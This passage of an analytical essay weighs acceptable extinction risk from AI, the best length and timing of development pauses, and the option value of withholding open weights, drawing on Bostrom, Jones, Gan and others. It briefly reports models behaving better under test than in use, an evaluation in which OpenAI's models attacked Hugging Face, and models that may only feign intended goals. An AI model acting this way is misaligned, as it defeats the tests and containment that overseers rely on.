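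This also explains most of the difference between Jones's and Bostrom's conclusions. Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 applies to years of life, whereas Jones's coefficients apply to consumption within a year, so someone could consistently accept both. Such a person might refuse a 10% risk for an AI that makes everyone rich but accept it for an AI that cures ageing. The case for accepting large risks therefore depends mainly on medicine. If most of the gains from AI are cheaper goods and services, the acceptable risk is a few percent for anyone whose coefficient is 2 or more.

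### Counting people who do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, people who may exist in the future also count, so the loss from extinction is far larger. Bostrom (2003) estimated its scale in *Astronomical Waste* by supposing that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and that a technologically mature civilisation could support 10 billion people around each. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. With computer-simulated minds in place of biological people, the figure would be about 10^29 lives per second.

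Although this reasoning seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction forfeits all of it. If the future could last for one billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time. Bostrom therefore concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by one part in 100 million.

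However, the argument favours a delay but not a permanent ban. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If reaching the stars requires superintelligence, a permanent ban would also count as an existential catastrophe. On the impersonal view, a pause would do more harm than good if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but had a 2% chance of becoming permanent.

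Jones's results seem to point the other way, but they are compatible with Bostrom's because the two compare different alternatives. With a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk of an AI that brings infinite consumption and longer lives rises from 30% to 91% when Jones reduces the discount rate so that later generations count for more. Without the longer lives, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. Jones compares adopting the AI with never adopting it, so refusing it means every later generation lives half as long. Bostrom compares reaching a great future with reaching the same future later. If society can have the same AI in ten years at a lower risk, a large stake in the future is a reason to wait.

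Bostrom writes that the impersonal argument could accommodate time discounting only at a minute rate. At 1% a year, a ten-year delay would reduce the future's value by nearly a tenth, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk by nearly ten percentage points. Many philosophers think that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live, which would rule out a rate of 1%. Some people reject the impersonal view as monstrous because, if 10^23 possible people have full weight, the eight billion alive now become negligible by comparison.

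People alive today often care about what happens after their deaths, and a person-affecting view can take an intermediate position by counting that concern as one of their interests. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life. Going ahead is then worth 1,400 + 40 years if it succeeds, and holding back is worth 40 + 40. This concern for posterity has more effect on the limit when the promised gains are modest, lowering it from 33% to 20% in the 60-year case but only from 97% to 94% in the go/no-go model.

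### Should anyone accept such a gamble?

Suppose someone offered to kill 97% of the world's population today, chosen at random, and give each survivor a life of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 that people have now, so the go/no-go model ranks the offer above the status quo. The model gives the same value to a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that his risk figure can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die.

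Almost everyone would find the offer abhorrent. Critics of the model add that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the gamble even worse than the offer, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, while extinction would leave no one to have them. The objection also applies at risks far below 97%. At a risk of 5%, the equivalent offer is to kill 400 million people so that the rest can live for centuries.

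Defenders of the model have some good replies. The model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, and a policy can do that and still be wrong. The offer also leaves a few people with everything and the rest with nothing, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes. And rounding people up to kill them is arguably different from letting a dangerous technology go ahead. However, the model leaves out both equality and the wrongness of killing. Once they count, 97% is no longer the limit of acceptable risk, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Jones admits to a similar gap in his own calculations, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He expects people who see a difference to set more cautious limits.

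A separate objection is that nobody has agreed to the gamble. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, but whoever launches it would be deciding for everyone, not just for themselves as a surgical patient does. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström considers the possible reply that people are confused about what they want and would prefer the gamble if they thought clearly. He calls this a kind of paternalism, and does not favour a version of it that offers radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everybody. In earlier work he argued that informed consent is important when someone proposes to risk everything.

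Consent is hard to apply here because a pause also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and some of those who die during a long pause would gladly have taken the risk of a launch. Requiring everyone's consent would make both launches and pauses impossible, because any one person on Earth could veto either.

One response is that a launch that kills people harms them, while a pause only fails to save them. A factory harms the people who get cancer from its pollution, but a scientist who retires before finding a cure does not harm the patients it would have saved. It is harder to say whether a government that forbids the scientist to work harms those patients, and an enforced moratorium looks more like that case. Expected utility theory does not settle whether the distinction matters, since it counts a death the same way whatever caused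 it. The consent objection seems strongest against a company that decides alone, because a company has no claim to speak for the people it puts at risk. An elected government has a somewhat better claim, at least for its own citizens.

### Would an AI civilisation be a loss?

The impersonal case for delay also has a weakness, because AI systems that displaced humanity could go on to build a civilisation themselves, whereas an asteroid that destroyed humanity might leave nothing of value behind. If those systems were conscious and lived good lives, a utilitarian who gives equal weight to all minds could not treat human extinction as the loss of everything. Some opponents of delay conclude that the usual argument for it depends on a preference for the human species rather than on utilitarian reasoning. In their view, the catastrophe would mainly harm the people alive when it happens, who also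 have a great deal to gain from faster medical progress.

Let k be the value of the AI civilisation as a fraction of the value of the future that humans would have shaped. Preventing one percentage point of risk is then worth 10 million × (1 − k) years of delay, which is a million years if k is 0.9 and a thousand years if k is 0.9999. The argument for delay therefore fails only if the AI civilisation would be almost exactly as good as the human one, or better.

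Opponents of delay answer that we know too little about future AI systems to assume that k is below 1, and that these systems could just as well turn out to be better than us. A commenter in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that the kind of beings that exist may matter much more than their number. He cares about the preferences he would endorse after reflection, and has some reason to expect other thoughtful humans to arrive at similar ones. He has less reason to expect this of an AI system whose goals came about by accident. If the future is full of minds that pursue something worthless, k could be close to zero.

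Ignorance about k doesn't make its expected value 1, because the chance of a much better civilisation would have to balance the chance of a worthless one exactly, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But nobody has good evidence about whether the expected value is above or below 1. A utilitarian who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future needs some reason to think that humans would make better use of that future than AI would, such as doubts about whether AI systems would be conscious. Someone without such a reason can appeal only to the interests of people alive today, which lead to the much higher risk limits of the go/no-go model.

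### How the limits compare with estimates of the risk

Estimates of the risk to compare with these limits vary widely. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% probability that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have strong track records, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave a median of 3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, consider disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence.

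The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below every limit in Jones's second model. At the experts' 3%, an AI that brings only fast growth would be worth the risk if the risk-aversion coefficient is 2 but not if it is 3. The researchers' 5% is almost exactly at the limit for a coefficient of 2. At 10%, such an AI would not be worth the risk with either coefficient, but one that also doubles life expectancy would be. Near-certainty of disaster exceeds even Bostrom's limit of 97%. On the impersonal view, any of these risks would justify waiting if waiting reduced it even slightly.

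Two people who both accept the survey's 5% can reach opposite conclusions if one expects AI to lengthen lives and the other expects it only to raise consumption. Settling the probability would end the argument only if it were extremely low or extremely high.

The comparison is also rough. Both surveys predate the frontier AI systems of 2026. The AI Impacts question included permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, while the limits above concern death. A forecast of extinction by 2100 also includes the possibility that nobody builds dangerously capable AI by then. Someone who gives that possibility even odds and forecasts a 3% chance of extinction believes the risk is about 6% if such AI is built. The models require an estimate of the risk of launching a particular system at a particular time, which none of these surveys covered.

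### If expected utility is the wrong rule

Some people would not settle on a single probability, because estimates range from under 1% to near-certainty. A cautious rule, which is a form of maximin, is to calculate each option's expected utility at the least favourable probability in the range and choose the option with the highest result. If the risk of launching lies between 1% and 50%, only the 50% matters. A launch that would bring 1,400 years if it succeeded is then worth at least 700 years, compared with 40 for not launching, so the rule favours launching. It would favour not launching if success brought only 60 years, because the launch could then be worth as little as 30.

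The rule does not always favor holding back. If wars and pandemics could reduce life expectancy without AI from 40 years to 25, the 60-year launch again has the better worst case, at 30 years. The result depends heavily on whether people apply the same pessimism to both options.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed another alternative, risk-weighted expected utility. In ordinary risk aversion, people avoid risk because each extra good is worth less to them. In Buchak's theory, they can also dislike the spread of possible outcomes, and so give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. One simple version squares that chance, so that a 90% probability of success counts as 81%. If the value of holding back is guaranteed, the go/no-go limit then falls from 97% to 83%, the limit in the 60-year case from 33% to 18%, and Jones's limit from 4.9% to about 2.5%. Low limits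 fall by about half, while the high limit that comes from an enormous prize falls by a much smaller proportion. But the outcome of holding back is uncertain too, and if it could also end very badly, the same adjustment would make it less attractive.

The impersonal view raises a different worry, that tiny probabilities of vast stakes can outweigh everything else. Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a threshold, say one in a million. That would block the claim that a ten-year delay is worthwhile for a reduction in risk of one part in 100 million. It would not affect a reduction of one percentage point, which is far above any plausible threshold. Most people who want a pause believe it would reduce the risk by at least that much, so they can accept the threshold and still support a pause.

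A threshold can also lead people to ignore risks that add up. If 10,000 decisions each carry a one-in-10-million chance of extinction, someone who judges them one at a time will ignore every risk and accept a total of about one in 1,000. Anyone who uses a threshold should apply it to a whole policy, such as always publishing frontier weights, rather than to each release.

### What one release could justify

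The acceptable risk is far lower for a typical open-weight release, because the gain is far smaller. Suppose that publishing a model's weights raised everyone's consumption by 1% forever, compared with offering hosted access to the same model. That would be an extraordinary result for a single release. Using Jones's value of a year of life, this gain would justify an added extinction risk of about 0.17%, or one in 600.

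This figure is practically the same for log utility and for risk-aversion coefficients of 2 and 3, because all of these utility functions are close to a straight line over a gain of 1%. Their curvature matters when consumption rises 55-fold. The debate about bounded utility is therefore important for deciding whether to launch transformative AI, but it hardly affects the decision to publish one more model, which depends much more on the size of the gain and the value that people place on their lives.

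The gain would probably not last, either. If a better AI model replaced this one after a year, and each year counted 2% less than the one before, as in Jones's second model without AI, the limit would drop to about one in 30,000.

However, a release is more likely to cause a survivable disaster than extinction. If the worst realistic outcome were a pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population, a person-affecting view would count the loss as a hundredth of extinction. The one-year gain would then justify an added risk of such a pandemic of about one in 300. On the impersonal view, extinction is much more than 100 times as bad as the pandemic, provided that civilisation recovers from the pandemic. People who take that view therefore have less reason to oppose a release that might cause a terrible but survivable disaster than one that might help cause a permanent disaster.

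## What a pause buys over time

The go/no-go model compares launching advanced AI today with never launching it. A third choice is to launch it later, which may be best if safety work makes the system less dangerous in the meantime. But people would keep dying of other causes during the delay, including some who would have lived for centuries after a successful launch. The best length of delay depends mainly on how fast the risk falls, which nobody has measured.

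Most of the models here are again about launching superintelligence. They apply to a halt in training if the halt postpones the launch and safety work continues in the meantime. They apply to an open-weight release only if publishing the weights is what exposes the world to the danger.

### The best date to launch

Bostrom turns the go/no-go model into a timing model by assuming that safety work lowers the risk at a steady rate. If launching today has a risk p0 of killing everyone, the risk of launching after t years is P = p0 × e^(−rt), where r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls 10% a year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The yearly death rate is m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one.

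A person's expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1

The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. At the best date, waiting slightly longer makes no difference, so the derivative of E(t) is zero. Dividing out the common factors leaves

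r × P = m0 × (1 − P) − m1

The left side is the benefit of a little more safety work. The right side is the cost of waiting for it, which is the chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well, minus a small credit for the time lived while waiting. Solving for P gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

P* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

With risk falling 10% a year, P* is about 18.6%. The best delay is the time the risk takes to fall from p0 to P*:

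t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best delay is zero.

If the risk is 5% today, another year of safety work would lower it by half a percentage point, which adds 7 years to life expectancy (0.5% of 1,400). But a 2.5% chance of dying during that year subtracts about 32 years, so it is better to launch at once. If the risk is 50%, the same year of work lowers it by five points, which adds 70 years, while the chance of dying subtracts about 17. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, reaching that level takes about eight months.

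The 9.4-year wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch. The eight-month wait adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120, so skipping it would be a very small mistake.

The formula gives these delays for other rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
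| 2% | None | None | None | 20 years |
| 5% | None | None | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk hardly falls, people die during the wait while launching becomes little safer. If it falls very quickly, most of the reduction is soon achieved. Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. Even in the 80% column, the best delay drops to zero if the risk falls by only 0.5% a year. The one exception is that if the risk starts above 97% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

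### Impatience, better lives and other causes of death

The effect of pure time preference depends on how good life would be after the launch. With a starting risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, Bostrom's formulas give these delays:

| Life after a successful launch | No time preference | Time preference of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
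| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

If life would be no better after the launch, the launch offers only extra years in the distant future. An impatient person values those years little, so they have less reason to risk the years just ahead. If life would be much better, an impatient person wants it sooner. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, someone with a 3% time preference should still wait about 3.6 years, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

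Risk aversion lengthens the best delay. If life becomes twice as good and time preference is 3%, a curvature of 0.26 raises it from 6.7 years to about 8.4.

The best delay also depends on the death rate before the launch. Bostrom thinks that AI systems just short of full generality could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best delay in the basic 50% case would fall from 9.4 years to 4.3. If treatments for ageing instead raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years without superintelligence, the best delay would be about 24 years.

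### Counting only extinction

Binder's deployment model leaves individual deaths out. Its goal is to maximise the chance that humanity ends up with a safe superintelligence, and the cost of waiting is the risk that something else causes extinction first. As Bostrom summarises the rule, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If λ is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and the risk of the launch falls at a constant rate r, then the risk at which to stop waiting is

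P* = λ / (λ + r)

This is Bostrom's threshold with λ in place of m0, and with m1 set to zero. The two models give different waiting times because Bostrom's death rate is 2.5% a year, while extinction from other causes is much less likely. If λ is 0.1% and the launch risk falls 10% a year, one should wait until that risk is about 1%. From a starting risk of 5%, that takes about 16 years, whereas Bostrom's formula gives no delay. From 50%, it takes 38 years, compared with 9.4 under Bostrom's formula.

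This difference can make better safety techniques dangerous. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk of a launch from 25% to 15%. A developer who cares about people now alive would then launch, since 15% is below the 18.6% threshold, but the risk would still be 15 times the limit under Binder's rule for humanity as a whole.

### Delaying growth

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption, but each year of use carries a risk of extinction. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), adds a pause, which Jones did not include, and assumes 2% annual growth while the AI is off. This growth reduces the loss from doing without AI. In one case, it shortens the optimal period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

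Houlden first tested a six-month pause before the use of an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction. The pause lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases it does more harm than good, because it postpones the growth. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. The gain can then reach 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, compared with losses of around 0.4% in the less favourable cases.

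Houlden then looked for the best length of pause, assuming that each year of waiting cut the annual risk by 10% or 20%. In some cases the best pause was long. One lasted 5 years and cut the annual risk from 1% to about 0.6%, and another lasted 13 years and cut it to 0.27%. In most other cases the best choice was not to pause.

In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code behind this last result had mistakenly found local optima instead of global ones. Such a search can return "no pause" when a short pause is worse than none, even if a much longer one would be better than either. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in more cases, so the original table, which is still in the post, understates the case for pausing.

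A lower discount rate lengthens Houlden's pauses, while a higher rate lengthens the delay in Bostrom's basic case. This is because Houlden's AI makes each year richer but does not add years, so impatience is a reason to start early, as it is in Bostrom's cases where life gets better. Whether a patient society should wait longer than an impatient one therefore depends on what it expects AI to provide.

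### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research probably doesn't progress at a constant rate. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers work with weaker models and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into phases. Progress is moderate until the system is ready, then very rapid for some weeks or months, and still fast for about another year. It returns to its earlier rate for several years as the easier problems run out, and finally becomes very slow.

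Each rate of progress has its own threshold P*, and the rule is to keep waiting while the risk is above the threshold for the current rate. Suppose that after the system is ready, the risk falls at a rate of 90% a year for three months, then at 50% a year for one year, and then at 10% a year. The thresholds for these three periods are about 1%, 3.4% and 18.6%. With these invented rates, no time preference and no change in the quality of life, the best pauses are:

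| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause before launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% |
| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 15 months | 14% |
| 80% | 3 years | 19% |

With a constant fall of 10% a year, the best delays for the same risks ranged from zero to 14 years. Here they vary much less, because almost everyone should wait through the period of rapid progress and few should wait long after it ends. In Bostrom's more detailed versions, which include time preference and risk aversion, the best pause is likewise often months or a few years.

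Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the phase before the system is ready, which is worthwhile in many scenarios. Suppose someone is willing to wait five years and the risk starts at 50%. If the system is ready only at the end of the five years and they launch it immediately, the risk at launch is about 30%. If it is ready 15 months sooner and they use those months to make it safer, the risk is about 9%. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

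This advice depends on the finished system being safely contained until launch, because in the model all the danger comes at launch. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is a reason to doubt that containment will hold. The advice also requires a developer that will stop once the system is ready, when commercial pressure to deploy is likely to be strongest. Someone who doubts either condition has a reason to stop earlier, even if safety research is slower at that stage.

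The advice does not favour halting training now, because that would prolong the phase in which researchers work on weaker models. It also weighs against publishing the finished system's weights early, because later safety improvements would not reach every copy.

### Does safety actually improve during a pause?

All these results depend on safety research reducing the risk. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a pause would deprive that research of what it needs most, which is the chance to try ideas on a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. In 2023, a pause would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well.

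Belrose cites the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as historical evidence. Researchers then had nothing like a general system to study, so they wrote theory, debated philosophy and ran toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a leader in the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Once capable language models arrived, developers learned to turn them into helpful assistants by training them on human feedback.

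One reply is that this success may be superficial. Training on human feedback might teach a model to play a pleasant character without giving it the goals its developers intended. The failure of the earlier theory might only mean that the problem is very hard, and the newer methods could then fail too. The history also doesn't show what a pause would do today. The years before GPT-3 were not a pause, and researchers who stopped at the 2026 frontier could study models far more capable than GPT-4. There is fairly good evidence that working with real models helps, but it doesn't show that researchers have run out of things to learn from the models they already have.

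*Against Racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers race, AI systems spend less time at each level of capability, so researchers make less progress at each one. It also argues that competition draws people and computing power away from safety work.

These two arguments are compatible. Suppose researchers make one unit of safety progress a year with current models and three units a year with the next generation. A one-year pause now adds one unit, and it reduces later progress only if it shortens the time researchers get with the next generation. Belrose's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer a late pause to an early one. It is a reason to prefer no pause only if the pause shortens that time by more than four months, because researchers would then lose more than the one unit they gained.

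Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with those of a few years earlier. Gan finds this encouraging but says it does not give regulators a number they can rely on.

Gan's own scenario assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later risk. That is about 64% over a year, far more than the 10% in the earlier examples. Gan derives the rate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judges that strict safety rules could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. In Bostrom's basic formula, raising the yearly rate from 10% to 64% shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3 if the risk starts at 50%, but lengthens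 it from nothing to nine months if the risk starts at 5%. People who agree on today's risk can therefore disagree about how long to pause if they disagree about the speed of safety research.

### If progress comes only after decades

Some people expect a short pause to achieve almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an indefinite ban. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. By his account, they suggest that genetic engineering could produce people intelligent enough to do it safely during that time.

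To model this view, suppose the risk stays at 90% for 30 years and then drops to 10%, instead of falling steadily. With these assumptions and Bostrom's death rates, launching today gives people an expected 140 years of life. Launching after five years is worse, at 128 years, because some people die during the wait and the risk is no lower. Launching after 30 years is by far the best of the three options, at 616 years, even though more than half of the people alive today would be dead by then.

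The result depends on the initial risk being high. If it were 50%, launching today would give 700 years, which is better than waiting 30 years for the same drop to 10%. A long delay is therefore best for people now alive only if the current danger is very high and there is good reason to think the delay will eventually work.

A long delay also has more time to turn into a permanent one. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water and keeps deciding to go in a little later. The people in charge may change, and each new group may have its own reasons to wait. Some past moratoriums were short, including the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research, but governments have turned others into indefinite bans.

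In the basic model, at a starting risk of 50%, a planned wait of 9.4 years is better than launching today unless the wait has more than a 24% chance of becoming permanent. At a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is eight months, and a one in 1,000 chance of it becoming permanent is enough to cancel the benefit.

### Chips and algorithms in the meantime

A pause on training does not necessarily stop progress in chips or algorithms. When the pause ends, developers could use several years of these improvements at once, and capabilities might jump. This accumulated potential is called an overhang. Belrose noted that the computing power available for a given price doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after 20 years. Most proposals for a pause did not restrict chip research, partly because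 the chips have many other uses.

A sudden jump would leave less time to notice and fix problems, and developers could no longer use well-tested, slightly weaker systems to help check the new ones. Better hardware also strengthens existing models during the pause, including open models that people have already downloaded, because it becomes cheaper to let them try many solutions and check their own work. In the extreme case that Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control them.

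Supporters of a pause reply that nobody sensible would lift every restriction at once. In Gan's scenario, an AI laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. A laboratory that waits a year could then repeat the path it would have followed, at the same speed, with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could spend the rest on safety research or serving customers. The overhang need not cause a jump, then, if regulators limit how much of the new computing power goes into building stronger models. Belrose doubts that politics would produce such a careful phase-out. He also thinks that even during a gradual one, the hardware that developers may legally use for training would improve faster than it would without a pause.

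Faster progress after a pause can lower risk. Gan divides the danger into the risk from each month of running a powerful model and the risk from each advance to a stronger one. A laboratory with more computing power spends fewer months at the most dangerous levels. For this reason, a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. Starting the same pause after about month 13 raises the probability, because the laboratory is then waiting with a much more dangerous model.

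This result assumes that a rapid advance is no more dangerous than a slow one to the same level. Belrose disagrees and attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps. If Belrose is right, the overhang could undo the benefit of a pause. This is less of a problem for a short pause because less overhang builds up.

### Early or late, short or long

Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions about when to pause. Gan's scenario covers 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. If development continues at full speed, the probability of catastrophe over this period is 75%, a figure that also comes from the AI Futures Project. During a 12-month pause, the computing power for capability research goes to safety research instead, and development then resumes a year behind schedule.

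The value of pausing for one more month, measured in cumulative risk, is

m × A − w

where m is the share of later risk that a month of research removes, A is all the risk still to come, and w is the danger of running the current model for that month. An early pause has a large A and a small w. By the end of the period most of the danger has passed or is already present in the current model, so pausing no longer helps. A late pause can still be better if researchers learn faster from stronger models, which raises m, or if early findings lose their usefulness as models change. Gan tests both possibilities:

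| Productivity of safety research | Early findings that stay useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples over the period | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples over the period | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting the pause late makes a clear difference only when both conditions hold, and even then it lowers the risk by just three points. Bostrom's case for a late pause is stronger partly because the system in his model does no harm before launch. In Gan's scenario, running a powerful system is dangerous even after the laboratory has stopped building stronger ones. Developers who can contain the system should follow Bostrom's advice and study the finished version. Those who cannot should stop while the system is still safe to run, and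 accept slower research.

Neither model supports halting at whatever level of capability developers have reached. Gan's period does not begin until AI fully automates software engineering. For people who care mainly about those now alive, the best-supported pause begins near the point of real danger and lasts for months or a few years, with most of the effort going into safety work. Longer pauses make sense for those who put much more weight on humanity's survival than on individual deaths, or who think the risk is very high and will take decades to fall. A pause without additional safety work is hard to justify on any of these models.

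Delaying an open-weight release has a different drawback, because the benefit of publishing the weights shrinks as better models appear. Suppose a model will be useful for two years, publishing its weights brings 10 units of benefit a year, and the expected harm from publishing today is 15 units. Publishing now has a net value of 20 − 15 = 5 units. If the expected harm falls 10% a year, publishing a year from now has a net value of 10 − 13.5 = −3.5 units, which is worse than publishing now or never publishing. But if three months of intensive work would halve the expected harm, publishing after that work has a net value of 17.5 − 7.5 = 10 units.

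## Irreversible release and the value of waiting

Published weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, but a developer who withholds weights can still publish them later. This asymmetry matters if someone might learn during the wait how dangerous the model is. The timing models above mostly assume that the decision-maker knows today's risk and how fast it will fall. Usually nobody knows either, and learning about them is one reason to wait.

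Option value is economists' standard measure of what it is worth to keep a choice open while information arrives. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it when its future value to people is unknown. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A planner who estimates the average value of each choice and picks the higher one treats both choices as final, although only development is. A planner who preserves the area can still develop it after learning that few people care about it. Ignoring option value leads planners to develop too often and companies to publish weights too often.

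### A two-period example

Suppose that a model will be useful for two periods, and that publishing its weights brings 10 units of benefit in each. There is a probability of 0.2 that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it in either period also causes a loss of 70. With these illustrative numbers, the developer's choices are worth:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
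| Publish now | 20 − 0.2 × 70 | 6 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | Never publish | 0 |

In the last case, publishing in the second period would be worth 10 − 14 = −4, so the developer should keep the weights private.

A developer who compared only publishing now with never publishing would publish, because publishing now has an expected utility of 6 and never publishing has 0. Waiting is valuable only for the information it provides. If it reveals the truth, it is better than both options, because it gives up 12 units of expected benefit but avoids an expected loss of 14.

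For the same expected loss, waiting is worth more when the danger is unlikely but severe. If the probability of danger is 0.1 and the loss is 140, publishing now is worth 6, but waiting to learn the truth is worth 9. If the probability is 0.4 and the loss is 35, publishing now and waiting are each worth 6. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a similar result for companies deciding when to adopt AI. More uncertainty about future AI, with the same average, makes waiting more valuable because a company that waits can still decline, and it leaves the value of immediate adoption unchanged. The irreversible step in that model is spending money to install a system, but the same reasoning applies to the spread of weights.

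Real tests miss things. Suppose they catch a share d of dangerous models and never reject a safe one. A dangerous model that slips through brings 10 units of benefit in the remaining period and a loss of 70, so it costs 60 overall, and this happens with probability 0.2 × (1 − d). Waiting is then worth

8 − 12 × (1 − d)

This is more than 6 only if d is greater than five-sixths, or about 83%. A developer whose tests catch three-quarters of dangerous models would do better to publish at once, even though it can never undo the release. Publishing at once is also better if the tests catch every dangerous model but reject more than a quarter of the safe ones.

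The 83% is so high because waiting uses up half of the model's useful life. If testing took only a tenth of it, the developer would give up 2 units of benefit instead of 10, and waiting would be better if the tests caught more than about 19% of dangerous models. A few weeks of testing is therefore much easier to justify than a year.

Information also has no value to a developer who will not act on it. Suppose the tests are perfect, but after a bad result the developer publishes anyway with probability q, perhaps because it has promised the model to customers. The effect is the same as if the tests missed a share q of dangerous models, so if q is more than one in six, the developer should have published at the start. A rival that publishes an equally capable model during the wait can also make the test results useless.

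Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only if the decision-maker expects to learn something and act on it. Tewari cites a similar warning from business strategy research that a delay is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, faces a limited loss in the meantime and still has a genuine decision to make.

### What tests can reveal before release

Nobody appears to have measured d for real models, and there are reasons to doubt that it exceeds 83%. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a model may behave better in a test than after release.

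Testers also have to judge what other people could turn the model into. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but Tse and colleagues describe research showing that unlearning methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers have defeated some of the best of these methods by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A developer who tested the model only before that fine-tuning would have wrongly judged it safe.

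A model can become more dangerous after the tests, for instance when someone connects it to better software tools. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training, architecture, tools or how people access it. Once the weights are published, outsiders make many of these changes, and a bad test result can no longer stop the release. The relevant d is therefore the share of models caught among all those that will become dangerous during their useful lives. This is lower than the share caught among those already dangerous on the day of the test.

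Tests are probably better at confirming that a model is harmless than at measuring how dangerous a capable one is. If a skilled team spends weeks fine-tuning a model for cyberattacks and it still performs no better than models that anyone can already download, publishing it is unlikely to add much danger. A developer can be fairly confident about such a model after a short wait. Models near the frontier are harder to judge because there is no comparable model to measure them against.

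### Harms that appear only in use

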